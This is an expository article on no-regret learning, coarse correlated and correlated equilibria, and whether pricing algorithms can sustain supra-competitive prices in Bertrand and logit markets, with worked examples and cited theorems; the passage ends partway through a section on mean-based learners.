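# Coarse correlated equilibria, no-regret learning and tacit collusion among AI agents

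## Regret, equilibrium and price competition

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a coarse correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing beforehand to one fixed action. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 article by Moulin and Vial. Computer scientists care about it because when several programs play a game repeatedly, and each does at least as well as its best single action would have done in hindsight, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

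Much of the recent interest in this fact comes from pricing. Online sellers increasingly let software set their prices, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites figures showing that more than 130 companies were selling such software by 2021. If these programs settle on prices well above the competitive level, buyers pay more even though the sellers never communicated. Some coarse correlated equilibria of pricing games have such high prices, so no-regret learning does not by itself rule them out. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Following the debate requires an understanding of the pricing games, two measures of regret and three kinds of equilibrium.

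### Two models of price competition

In Bertrand competition, sellers of the same good set prices at the same time. The seller with the lowest price gets the whole market, and sellers who tie for the lowest price share it. The model goes back to the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand in 1883. Bichler and colleagues use a small version with two sellers, no costs and nine allowed prices, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Suppose there are 100 potential buyers, of whom 100(1 − p) buy when the lowest price is p. If only one seller charges p, that seller earns 100p(1 − p). If both charge it, each earns half that.

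A monopolist in this market would charge 0.5 and earn 25. If two sellers both charge 0.5, they earn 12.5 each, but either could cut its price to 0.4, take every buyer and earn 24. At 0.4 each earns 12 and could earn 21 by cutting to 0.3. At 0.3 each earns 10.5 and could earn 16 by cutting to 0.2, and at 0.2 each earns 8 and could earn 9 by cutting to 0.1. Undercutting stops at 0.1, where each earns 4.5, because the grid has no lower price and a seller that raised its price would sell nothing. With a finer grid, undercutting stops closer to cost. In the textbook case of identical sellers and continuous prices, the price equals marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. If costs differ, the lower-cost seller only needs to price at or just below its rival's cost to win the buyers.

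All-or-nothing demand is a harsh assumption. Under logit demand a dearer seller keeps part of the market, and Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, chose this model for an experiment that much of the later literature takes as its starting point. Seller i has a product of quality $a_i$, a price $p_i$ and a unit cost $c_i$. Its sales and profit are

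$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}},\qquad \pi_i=(p_i-c_i)\,q_i .$$

The term with $a_0$ represents buyers who purchase none of the products. The parameter $\mu$ measures how different the products seem to buyers. As $\mu$ approaches zero, buyers treat the products as interchangeable.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither seller can earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. A seller that raises its price earns more per sale but loses some sales, and with identical sellers these effects balance where $p-c=\mu/(1-q)$. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. A single owner of both products would lose customers only to the option of not buying, so the condition becomes $p-c=\mu/(1-2q)$, which gives a higher price. The baseline market of Calvano and colleagues has two sellers with cost 1 and quality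 2, with $a_0=0$ and $\mu=1/4$. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47, or 47 percent above cost, and the monopoly price is about 1.93.

Sellers still have an incentive to undercut each other in this market. If one seller cuts its price from the monopoly level to 1.70, its profit rises from about 0.34 to 0.41. Its rival still sells to 24 percent of buyers, but the rival's profit falls to 0.22, roughly what each would earn at the competitive price.

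Calvano and colleagues place results between the benchmarks with a number they call the profit gain,

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. Zero means fully competitive and one means full monopoly. Small positive values need some care. The experimenters allowed fifteen evenly spaced prices, and the exact competitive price was not among them. Rounding it up to the next price on the grid already produces a gain of about 12 percent.

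A supra-competitive price is one above the competitive price, up to the monopoly price. Tacit collusion is sustained supra-competitive pricing without communication or agreement. Bichler and colleagues use "collusion" for an outcome in which prices stay supra-competitive because learning algorithms brought them there without anyone designing the algorithms to do so. Calvano and colleagues, following the economist Joseph Harrington, reserve the word for a mechanism that rewards sellers for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting prices.

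### Two kinds of regret

Regret is the gap between what a player earned and what it could have earned. Let a seller ask price $p^t$ in round $t$ while its rival asks $r^t$, and let $u(p,r)$ be its profit. Over $T$ rounds its external regret per round is

$$R^{\text{ext}}=\max_{p}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u(p,r^t)-u(p^t,r^t)\right].$$

This is how much more it would have earned by asking its best single price throughout. Swap regret allows a finer correction. For every price the seller used, one may name a replacement and apply it in exactly the rounds where the seller used that price. With $f$ for such a replacement rule,

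$$R^{\text{swap}}=\max_{f}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u(f(p^t),r^t)-u(p^t,r^t)\right].$$

A rule that replaces every price by the same one is a special case, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret.

Six rounds of the nine-price game show the difference. The three right-hand columns give the profit the seller would have made at a fixed price if the rival's prices had stayed the same.

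| Round | Rival's price | Seller's price | Seller's profit | At 0.2 | At 0.3 | At 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 24 | 16 | 21 | 24 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 16 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 24 | 16 | 21 | 24 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 16 | 16 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 24 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 16 | 16 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 96 | 96 | 94.5 | 72 |

The best fixed price, 0.2, would have earned 96 (the prices left out of the table do worse). The seller earned 96, so its external regret is zero. If it had asked 0.4 in all six rounds, it would have earned 72, and its external regret would have been 24 in total, or 4 per round.

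Swap regret treats the rounds at each price separately. In the rounds where the seller asked 0.4, it earned 48 and would have earned 52.5 by asking 0.3. In the rounds where it asked 0.2, it also earned 48, and no other price would have earned more. The best rule therefore replaces 0.4 with 0.3 and keeps 0.2. It gains 4.5 over the six rounds, so swap regret is 0.75 per round. The seller asked 0.4 mostly when its rival's price was high, but it did not fully exploit that pattern. External regret does not capture this because it evaluates all six rounds together.

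Both measures keep the rival's prices as they were, so neither accounts for the price cut a seller might have provoked by asking 0.2 throughout. This omission hardly matters for one small trader among thousands, but it can matter a great deal when there are only two sellers. Several of the disputes about algorithmic collusion start from it.

A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average external regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other players do. A no-swap-regret learner satisfies the same condition for swap regret.

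### Three kinds of equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium each player chooses independently, perhaps at random, and each choice is a best response to the others. In the nine-price game that means both sellers at 0.1. The other two concepts drop independence. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of actions from a known joint distribution $\sigma$ and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if no player wants to disobey after hearing its instruction. For every player $i$, every instruction $p_i$ and every alternative $p'$,

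$$\mathbb E_\sigma\left[u_i(p_i,p_{-i})\mid p_i\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_\sigma\left[u_i(p',p_{-i})\mid p_i\right],$$

where $p_{-i}$ stands for what the others do. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) the player must decide before it hears anything. It can follow the mediator come what may or commit to one fixed action, and following must be at least as good on average:

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\left[u_i(p_i,p_{-i})\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_\sigma\left[u_i(p',p_{-i})\right].$$

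Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium (CE), because when players act independently, a player learns nothing about the others' actions from her own instruction. Every CE is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), because a player who would follow each instruction after seeing it would also commit in advance to following them all.

Hartline distinguishes the three equilibrium concepts with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and −6 for each player in a tie. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose evenly at random, so they tie often and average −2. A mediator who draws evenly from the six combinations without a tie raises that average to 0. A player told "paper" then knows that the other was told rock or scissors with equal probability. Playing paper yields 0 on average and any switch risks a tie, so following the mediator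 is a CE.

If the mediator instead draws only from scissors against paper and paper against scissors, a player told "paper" knows that it will lose and would rather play rock, so this is not a CE. It is still a CCE, because always playing rock would win half the time and lose half the time, averaging 0, which is no better than following the mediator. Always playing paper or always playing scissors would sometimes tie.

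The same gap exists in the nine-price game. A price of 0.9 earns money only if the rival also charges 0.9, and a seller does better, whatever its rival charges, by charging 0.8 most of the time and 0.1 occasionally. Once 0.9 is eliminated for both sellers, the same argument eliminates 0.8, then 0.7, and so on until only 0.1 remains. A CE puts no weight on eliminated prices, so the only CE is the Nash equilibrium. A CCE can put weight on them, because a seller that decides whether to follow its instructions before seeing them may accept a bad one if they are good on average. Bichler and colleagues computed such a CCE by searching for the one furthest from the Nash equilibrium, so the example shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. The same search in a market with linear demand, where each seller's sales change in proportion to both prices, found only prices near the competitive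 one.

The gap also requires at least three prices. *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* (Monnot and Piliouras, 2017) proves that the two sets coincide in any game where every player has only two actions. With two actions, committing to "low" differs from following the mediator only when the instruction is "high", and a CE rules out exactly that deviation. The usual classroom model of collusion, which has only a high and a low price, therefore cannot exhibit this gap.

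### From vanishing regret to equilibrium

The link between learning and equilibrium takes a few lines. Let $\sigma_T$ be the record of play, the share of the first $T$ rounds in which each combination of prices occurred. Imagine a mediator who picks one of those rounds at random and tells each seller to ask what it asked in that round. A seller that follows expects its average profit over the $T$ rounds. A seller that ignores the mediator and always asks $p'$ expects the average profit that $p'$ would have earned. The largest difference between the two is

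$$\max_{p'}\ \mathbb E_{\sigma_T}\left[u_i(p',p_{-i})-u_i(p_i,p_{-i})\right]=R_i^{\text{ext}} .$$

If every seller's external regret is at most $\varepsilon$, then no seller can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by committing to a fixed price, so the record is a CCE to within $\varepsilon$. As regret vanishes, the record approaches the set of CCEs. The same argument, with a replacement rule $f(p_i)$ in place of $p'$, shows that the record approaches the set of CEs if every seller's swap regret vanishes. In the six-round table, the record meets the CCE condition for the seller but violates the CE condition by 0.75 per round.

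James Hannan showed in 1957 that there are algorithms whose external regret vanishes. The founding paper on learning that leads to correlated equilibrium, Foster and Vohra's *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, came forty years later. It considers two players who each forecast the other's play and choose the best response to that forecast for the current round. The forecasts are calibrated, meaning, for example, that an action occurs in about 30 percent of the rounds in which a player gave it a 30 percent chance. Such play leads to correlated equilibria, and every correlated equilibrium can be reached by some calibrated rule.

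In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell published a simpler procedure in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. Each player starts from its last action, say $j$, and works out, for every alternative $k$, how much more it would have earned by playing $k$ each time it had played $j$. It then switches to $k$ with a probability proportional to that amount, and otherwise repeats $j$. If all players do this, the record of play converges to the set of CEs with probability one. This condition matters because an opponent who knows the procedure could keep a lone user's regret positive. The article also gives a second procedure that avoids this weakness but requires the player to solve a system of equations in every round.

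### Why training settles for a coarse correlated equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium would be a more precise target, but under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can find one in a reasonable time for every two-player game. Hartline points out that if a central computer cannot do this, programs playing against each other cannot either. Particular games can be much easier, such as the nine-price game, which was solved in a paragraph.

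CCEs are easy by comparison. The conditions that define them are linear in the probabilities, so a linear programme, a standard optimisation routine, can find one. For two sellers with nine prices each there are 81 probabilities to choose and 18 inequalities to satisfy. A linear programme does need everyone's profit table, which competing sellers lack. Learning rules do without it. One of the best known, exponential weights, keeps a running total $U_p$ of what each price would have earned so far and chooses price $p$ with probability proportional to $(1+\varepsilon)^{U_p/h}$, where $h$ is the largest possible profit and $\varepsilon$ sets the speed of learning. With a suitable speed, its expected external regret per round after $n$ rounds with $k$ prices is at most

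$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}} .$$

The randomness is essential. An adversary who can predict a deterministic rule's next choice can keep its regret from ever vanishing.

In the nine-price game, the bound is about 0.74 per round after 10,000 rounds if the seller learns what every price would have earned. A real seller usually sees only the profit from the price it charged, and has to try other prices occasionally to estimate what they would earn. Exp3, a variant of exponential weights, works this way, and the best bound Hartline quotes for it is about 2.9 per round after 10,000 rounds. That is a weak guarantee when the competitive profit is 4.5, and the bound takes a million rounds to fall to 0.29. These are worst-case bounds, and actual learning may be far quicker.

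Low swap regret is harder to achieve than low external regret. Blum and Mansour's method runs one copy of an external-regret algorithm for each price and combines their recommendations. With nine prices and full information, the resulting bound on swap regret is three times the bound on external regret. Low external regret is the more common guarantee, and it ensures only a CCE.

### What the guarantee leaves open

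The theorem concerns the record of joint play and does not imply that prices settle down. In Hartline's rock-paper-scissors game, if the two players take turns switching to the best response, they cycle forever through the six combinations that are not ties. The record converges to the even mixture over those six, which is a CE, but play never settles. Two pricing programs could likewise cycle up and down the price grid with no regret on either side. Even the record need not converge to a single distribution. Hart and Mas-Colell state that it approaches a set of distributions and may keep moving near that set.

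The no-regret guarantee also doesn't determine which CCE the players approach. Monnot and Piliouras proved that in principle it could be any of them. In their construction, the chosen CCE is written as a repeating list of joint moves. Each player follows its part of the list as long as everyone else does, and switches permanently to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if anyone departs from it. While everyone follows the list, the definition of a CCE ensures that no player builds up regret beyond the current pass through it. After a departure, the fallback algorithm limits any further regret. Each player is therefore a no-regret learner against any opponent, and together they reproduce the chosen CCE exactly. Monnot and Piliouras used a similar method to build no-regret learners that come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium when they play each other.

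These players follow a script written in advance, whereas two sellers who install pricing software independently have no such script. The construction therefore does not establish which prices exponential weights or any other standard algorithm will reach. It does mean that a proof of competitive pricing must rely on something besides the absence of external regret, such as how a particular algorithm learns or the shape of demand in a particular market.

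## The case that no-regret learning leaves room for collusive prices

Vanishing external regret guarantees only that play ends up somewhere in the set of CCEs, so concern about collusion depends on how high prices in that set can go. This can be worked out exactly for a simple market in which two Bertrand sellers have no costs and buyers want one unit in total at any price up to 1. A monopolist would charge 1 and earn 1, while the competitive price is zero.

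### A collusive pattern without regret

Suppose both sellers charge the same price $x$ in every round, and $x$ varies at random so that

$$\Pr(x\ge t)=\frac{B}{t}\qquad\text{for } B\le t\le 1 ,$$

where $B$ is a number still to be chosen. The price never falls below $B$, and it equals 1 with probability $B$.

A seller that abandoned this pattern for a fixed price $p$ between $B$ and 1 would win the whole market whenever $x$ was above $p$. This happens with probability $B/p$, so the seller would earn $p\times B/p=B$. With a higher $p$, it would earn more per sale but win fewer rounds, and under this distribution the two effects cancel. With a fixed price below $B$, it would win every round but earn less than $B$. With a fixed price of 1, it could at best tie, and would earn $B/2$. So the seller can't earn more than $B$ with any fixed price.

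A seller that stays with the pattern gets half of every sale. Its average profit is half the average price:

$$\frac12\left(B+\int_B^1\frac{B}{t}\,dt\right)=\frac B2\left(1+\ln\frac1B\right).$$

This is at least $B$ whenever $\ln(1/B)\ge 1$, which means $B\le 1/e$, or about 0.37. Every pattern that meets this condition is therefore a CCE. Prices are highest when $B=1/e$, where they average $2/e$, about 0.74 of the monopoly price. Each seller then earns 0.37 per round, compared with 0.5 in a perfect cartel and nothing in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. Both sellers charge the monopoly price in 37 percent of rounds.

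Neither seller has any external regret, although each could have taken the whole market in every round by charging slightly less. A fixed price cannot exploit that opportunity because it does not move with the rival's price, but a swap rule can. If a seller replaces each price it used with the next one down on a fine grid, it sells to all the buyers instead of half, at almost the same price, and its profit rises from 0.37 to nearly 0.74. Its swap regret is almost as large as its original profit, so the pattern is far from a CE.

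With $n$ sellers, each gets only $1/n$ of the sale, while a seller who undercuts the others still takes all of it. The condition becomes $\frac1n(1+\ln\frac1B)\ge1$, so $B$ can be at most $1/e^{\,n-1}$, and the average price is at most $n/e^{\,n-1}$.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit per seller | Profit per seller in a perfect cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
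| 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

No CCE of this market earns the sellers more than the pattern above. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when sellers have equal costs, any CCE can be converted into one in which they all charge the same price, with no change in total profit. The conversion shuffles the sellers' roles at random, then lowers every price in a round to the lowest one, which buyers were already paying. If each seller earns $U$ in the converted CCE, switching to a fixed price $p$ must not earn a seller more than $U$, so the market price can exceed $p$ with probability at most $U/p$. The pattern above reaches that limit at every price, with $B=U$.

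### Other demand curves and unequal costs

Demand that stays constant up to a cut-off is a special case. The earliest result of this kind, by Nadav and Piliouras in 2010, used the more ordinary case of linear demand, where sales fall steadily as the price rises. They showed that there is then a CCE that gives both Bertrand sellers substantial profits. Ligett and Piliouras (2011), in *Beating the Best Nash without Regret*, present this as a way out of the Bertrand paradox, the textbook prediction that two sellers are enough to push the price down to cost. The high-price CCE that Bichler and colleagues found by computer search in the nine-price game is another example with linear demand.

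Maiti and colleagues removed the restriction on demand. Their sellers choose from $k$ evenly spaced prices up to 1 and have the same unit cost $c$, and demand $f(p)$ may take any shape as long as it never rises with the price. Write $s(p)=(p-c)f(p)$ for what a monopolist would earn at price $p$, and $S(p)$ for the most it could earn at any price up to $p$. Both sellers again charge a common random price, this time with

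$$\Pr(x\ge p)=\frac{B}{S(p)}$$

from the lowest price at which $S$ reaches $B$ up to the monopoly price. A fixed price $p$ earns at most $s(p)\times B/S(p)$, which cannot exceed $B$. Maiti and colleagues set $B$ to $1/(2e^2)$ of the monopoly profit and prove that each seller then earns at least $B$ by staying with the pattern. The construction fails when the grid is so coarse that a single step above cost already yields a monopolist more than $B$. In that case both sellers can simply charge that price, which is a Nash equilibrium, and each earns at least half of $B$. The theorem therefore guarantees each seller at least $1/(4e^2)$ of the monopoly profit, or about 3.4 percent.

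The sellers can achieve far more than that guarantee. When Maiti and colleagues computed the best CCE for grids of 10 to 100 prices, with constant, linear, quadratic and exponential demand, each seller's share of the monopoly profit approached $1/e$, or about 37 percent, as the grid became finer. On a fine grid, the calculation for the simple market carries over to any demand curve if the monopolist's profit $s$ replaces the price, so the limit is the same whatever the shape of demand. Prices do depend on the shape. With demand $1-p$ and no costs, a monopolist charges 0.5, and the average price in the most profitable CCE is about 0.30.

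The decline with the number of sellers also holds in general. Let $D$ be the demand at one price step above cost. For any non-increasing demand, Maiti and colleagues prove that the sellers' combined profit in a CCE cannot exceed

$$D\left(\frac4k+n(1-c)\,e^{\,1-n/2}\right).$$

The first term vanishes as the grid becomes finer, and the second shrinks exponentially in $n$. The bound is loose. In the zero-cost, unit-demand market with five sellers, it allows more than the monopoly profit, so it rules nothing out. With ten sellers, it allows a profit of about 0.18, while the true maximum is 0.001. Their computations are closer to the table above, with negligible profits beyond five sellers. So even on the most pessimistic reading of the no-regret guarantee, there is little to worry about in markets with many similar sellers of one good, unlike markets with two or three.

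Maiti and colleagues prove that even when sellers have unequal costs, some CCE gives each seller a fixed fraction of what it would earn as a monopolist. The result holds for a broad class of demand curves, including the four they computed. Unequal costs ought to make collusion harder, since the low-cost seller can win the market at a price its rival cannot match. By their definition this CCE sustains high prices, because prices are high in some fixed share of rounds. But the CCE constructed in their proof is a weak example of collusion. With costs of 0 and 0.5 and unit demand up to a price of 1, the textbook competitive price is about 0.5, just low enough to keep the high-cost seller out. In the proof's CCE, the low-cost seller charges about 0.01 in more than 99 percent of rounds, and prices are high only in the rest. The average price is below 0.02, so buyers would much prefer this CCE to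 the competitive outcome.

Other CCEs of the same market are worse for buyers. In one of them, the market price is $0.5+y$, where $y$ follows the distribution of the simple market but runs from $B$ to 0.5, with $B=0.5/e^2\approx0.068$. When the price is below 1, the low-cost seller makes the sale and the high-cost seller's price is one small step above. In the 14 percent of rounds when the price reaches 1, the high-cost seller undercuts by one step and makes the sale.

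- The high-cost seller earns 0.5 in 14 percent of rounds, or 0.068 on average, and on a fine grid no fixed price would earn it noticeably more.
- The low-cost seller averages 0.568. Its best fixed price is also 0.568, which would win every round and earn the same amount.

The average price is 0.70, well above the textbook 0.5. Maiti and colleagues' computations also suggest larger profits than the small ones in their proof. In the CCE that is best for the high-cost seller, each seller earns a roughly constant share of its own monopoly profit as the cost gap widens. The two sellers' shares diverge only when the higher cost nears the maximum price.

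### Logit demand

In all of these markets, the cheapest seller gets every customer, which makes undercutting unusually profitable and charging more unusually costly. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, ask whether the gap remains under logit demand, where the more expensive seller keeps some customers. They simplify the model by requiring everyone to buy and setting costs to zero. In their units, a seller that charges $p$ against a rival's $r$ earns $p/(1+e^{p-r})$. The competitive price is 2, and the monopoly price is infinite because buyers must buy from someone.

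They prove that for any target $V$ above 2 there is a CCE in which both sellers always charge at least $V$. In the construction, both sellers usually charge $V$, with probability $q$, and occasionally both charge a much higher price $H$, with probability $1-q$. These probabilities satisfy $qV=(1-q)H$, so that the rare rounds contribute as much profit as the common ones.

When $V=3$ and $H=21$, both sellers charge 3 in seven rounds out of eight and 21 in the eighth. They split the market in every round, and each averages 2.625, compared with 1 at the competitive price. A seller who instead always charged a little below 3 would do well in the seven rounds but give up most of the high profit in the eighth, averaging about 1.7. The best fixed price is about 18, which captures nearly the whole market when the rival charges 21 and sells almost nothing otherwise. It averages about 2.14, which is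 still less than the seller earns by following the pattern.

Nisan and Zerah prove this for every target. An undercutter facing a rival price $r$ above 2 always earns less than $r-1$. That margin of 1 is enough to rule out every fixed price when $H^2e^{-H/V}\le V^2e^{-V}$, which holds for all sufficiently large $H$ because $e^{-H/V}$ shrinks faster than $H^2$ grows.

The result depends heavily on captive buyers, because the construction needs rare rounds in which the market still buys at enormous prices. The theorem does not cover the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, where buyers can choose not to buy. Joint profit in that market falls once the price passes the monopoly level, so no price can serve as $H$. Bichler and colleagues also failed to find high-price CCEs under linear demand with differentiated products, which is a further reason for caution. The all-or-nothing results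 are more secure, since their only unusual assumption about buyers is that they choose the cheapest seller.

### Why correlated equilibria stay near cost

The stronger guarantee of no swap regret rules out collusive prices in these markets. Jann and Schottmüller (2014), in *Correlated equilibria in homogenous good Bertrand competition*, prove that when two sellers of the same good have equal costs and can charge any price, the only CE is for both to charge cost. Their proof cannot use the step-by-step elimination from the nine-price game, because with continuous prices every price is a best response to a rival that charges cost, as no response earns anything.

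The proof is by contradiction. Suppose costs are zero and buyers pay positive prices in some CE, the highest being $\bar p$. Consider a seller that follows its instructions except when they fall between $\tfrac34\bar p$ and $\bar p$, when it charges $\tfrac34\bar p$ instead. The seller gives up at most a quarter of the price on sales it would have made anyway, but it also wins the rounds in which both prices were in this range and its rival's was lower. In a symmetric equilibrium, those rounds are as frequent as the ones the seller was already winning there, so its sales in that range double. (An earlier step rules out ties at high prices, since either seller would gain by going slightly lower.) The deviation is therefore profitable, which contradicts the assumption that this was a CE. The CCE in the simple market is not a CE because its sellers would gain by lowering only their high prices,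 a change that external regret does not consider.

Jann and Schottmüller extend the argument to any number of sellers with different costs and show that the market price never exceeds the second-lowest cost. Their proof requires monopoly profit to be bounded. Baye and Morgan showed in 1999 that, without this bound, sellers can earn any positive finite profit even in a Nash equilibrium, in which they randomise their prices.

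Real prices come in steps, and Maiti and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a grid of prices. In any CE between two sellers with equal costs, each earns at most one price step times the demand at one step above cost. If prices move in cents, that is at most one cent for each unit the market would buy at a cent above cost. Nisan and Zerah prove that in logit markets, too, repeatedly eliminating dominated prices leaves only prices within two grid steps of the competitive price. A CE puts no weight on eliminated prices, so all its prices lie within that range.

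The CE limit is an upper bound, and prices can fall well below it when sellers' costs differ. Maiti and colleagues ran pairs of no-swap-regret learners for ten million rounds on a grid of 100 prices, with one seller's cost at zero. When the other's cost was 0.5, the most common market price was close to 0.5, as the textbook predicts. When it was 1, the most common price was only about 0.8. That price rose when the high-cost seller learned faster and fell when the low-cost seller did. The upper bound is guaranteed only if both sellers have no swap regret. Maiti and colleagues construct a high-price outcome in which one seller meets that standard and the other meets only the weaker standard of no external regret.

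### From an equilibrium to a pair of learners

The argument so far concerns distributions of prices. The scripted players of Monnot and Piliouras connect it to learning programs. These players follow a CCE move by move and switch to an ordinary algorithm if anyone departs from the script. In the simple market with prices in steps of 0.1, a script of ten rounds is enough. Both sellers charge 1.0 four times, 0.8 once, 0.6 twice and 0.4 three times, and then start again. The average price is 0.72, and each seller earns 3.6 per cycle. Against a rival that keeps to the script, a seller charging a fixed price would have earned the following amounts per cycle.

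| Fixed price | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

No fixed price would have earned more than 3.6, so external regret is exactly zero at the end of every cycle. Charging one step less than the actual price in every round would have earned 6.2.

Maiti and colleagues give a version for any CCE between two sellers. For a run of $T$ rounds, they construct a cycle of about $\sqrt T$ rounds in which each pair of prices appears roughly in proportion to its probability in the CCE. Rounding the probabilities to whole numbers of rounds leaves a little regret, but the average regret per round shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

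This is plainly an artificial model of pricing software. Neither program learns anything while the script runs, and if one faced an independently written rival, it would probably detect a mismatch within a few rounds and compete normally from then on. Matching scripts would suggest that someone had coordinated the programs, whereas the research is motivated by collusion that arises spontaneously.

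Natural learners do sometimes reach outcomes better than any Nash equilibrium without being scripted to do so. Ligett and Piliouras describe a game they built with Kleinberg and Tardos to show this. Three players in a ring each choose heads or tails, and each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and that of the player behind. A player gets 0 for matching that player, 1 for playing heads against tails, and $M \ge 1$ for playing tails against heads. The only Nash equilibrium gives the three a total of $3M/(M+1)$, always below 3. When all three follow the replicator dynamics, a continuous-time version of exponential weights, play instead settles into a cycle of six outcomes, each with a total payoff of $M+1$. With $M=10$, that is 11 instead of about 2.7. The example refutes any general claim that simple learning cannot beat Nash equilibrium, but the game lacks the undercutting that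 drives prices down in a market.

The theorists mostly distinguish between showing that no-regret learners can sustain high prices and predicting that they will. Maiti and colleagues note that their theorem does not imply that an arbitrary no-regret learner will keep prices high. Guarantees about particular learners, they write, "cannot be derived from the no-external-regret property alone" and require assumptions about how a program explores and updates its prices. Nisan and Zerah are less careful in one place, concluding from their construction that "standard" no-external-regret algorithms can sustain arbitrarily high prices. Their proof shows only that some no-regret algorithms can, and the two standard ones they simulated in the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues both converged to the competitive price.

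## The case that ordinary learning algorithms end at competitive prices

High-price CCEs matter in practice only if pricing programs reach them, and several theorists argue that standard programs do not. Besides having vanishing regret, most of these programs abandon any price that has done clearly worse than another. In a pricing game, this eliminates high prices one after another, the same process that keeps correlated equilibria close to the competitive price.

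### How multiplicative weights chooses a price

Multiplicative weights is another name for exponential weights. In the version that Nisan and Zerah analyse, the program starts by giving every price a weight of 1. It then repeats three steps in each round:

1. It draws a price at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
2. It works out what every price on the grid would have earned against the rival's actual price.
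3. It multiplies each price's weight by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is what that price would have earned and $\eta$ is a small positive number, the learning rate.

The ratio between two prices' weights therefore depends only on how much more one price would have earned in total than the other. In the simple Bertrand market, with ten prices from 0.1 to 1.0, the rival is equally likely to charge any of them at the start. The top row of the table shows what each price earns on average against this rival, and the lower rows show what it earns against a rival that no longer charges the higher prices.

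| Rival's prices (equally likely) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.095 | 0.170 | 0.225 | 0.260 | 0.275 | 0.270 | 0.245 | 0.200 | 0.135 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.120 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

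Against a rival that uses the full range of prices, a price of 0.5 earns the highest average profit and 1.0 earns the lowest. With a learning rate of 0.005, 4,000 rounds at these averages would cut the weight on 1.0 to about 1 percent of the weight on 0.5. But the averages change, because the rival is shifting its own weights in the same way. As the rival's high prices become rare, the most profitable reply falls from 0.5 to 0.3, then to 0.2, then to 0.1.

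The general property at work here is that of a mean-based learner, a term from a 2018 paper by Mark Braverman and colleagues. Let $\bar u_t(p)$ be the average profit that price $p$ would have earned in the rounds before $t$. An algorithm is mean-based if there is a sequence of thresholds $\gamma_t$, shrinking to zero, such that

$$\bar u_t(p')-\bar u_t(p)>\gamma_t\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr(\text{it charges } p \text{ in round } t)\le\gamma_t .$$

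This means the algorithm almost never charges $p$ once another price has a clearly better average. Multiplicative weights qualifies if its learning rate is fixed to suit a known number of rounds. A version of Exp3 and follow-the-perturbed-leader also qualify. The latter adds random noise to each price's running total and charges the price with the highest result.

### Elimination from the top of the grid

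On the ten-price grid, 1.0 is never a best response. If the rival charges 1.0 in a share $q$ of rounds, a seller that always charged 1.0 would earn $0.5q$ per round on average, while one that always charged 0.9 would earn at least $0.9q$. If the rival never charges 1.0, a price of 1.0 earns nothing, while 0.1 earns at least 0.05. So whatever the rival has charged, either 0.9 or 0.1 would have earned at least 0.023 more per round on average than 1.0. A mean-based learner almost entirely stops charging 1.0 once its threshold falls below 0.023.

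The same reasoning then applies to 0.9, but with a delay. The rival charged 1.0 in the early rounds, and 0.9 did very well against that price. Those rounds make up a shrinking share of the record as play continues. Eventually 0.9 earns money mainly in rounds when the rival also charges 0.9. A seller earns 0.45 in each of those rounds and would have earned 0.8 by charging 0.8. Both learners therefore drop 0.9, then 0.8, and so on until only 0.2 and 0.1 are left. The process stops there because, against a rival certain to charge 0.2, cutting to 0.1 doubles a seller's sales but halves its price, so the seller gains nothing.

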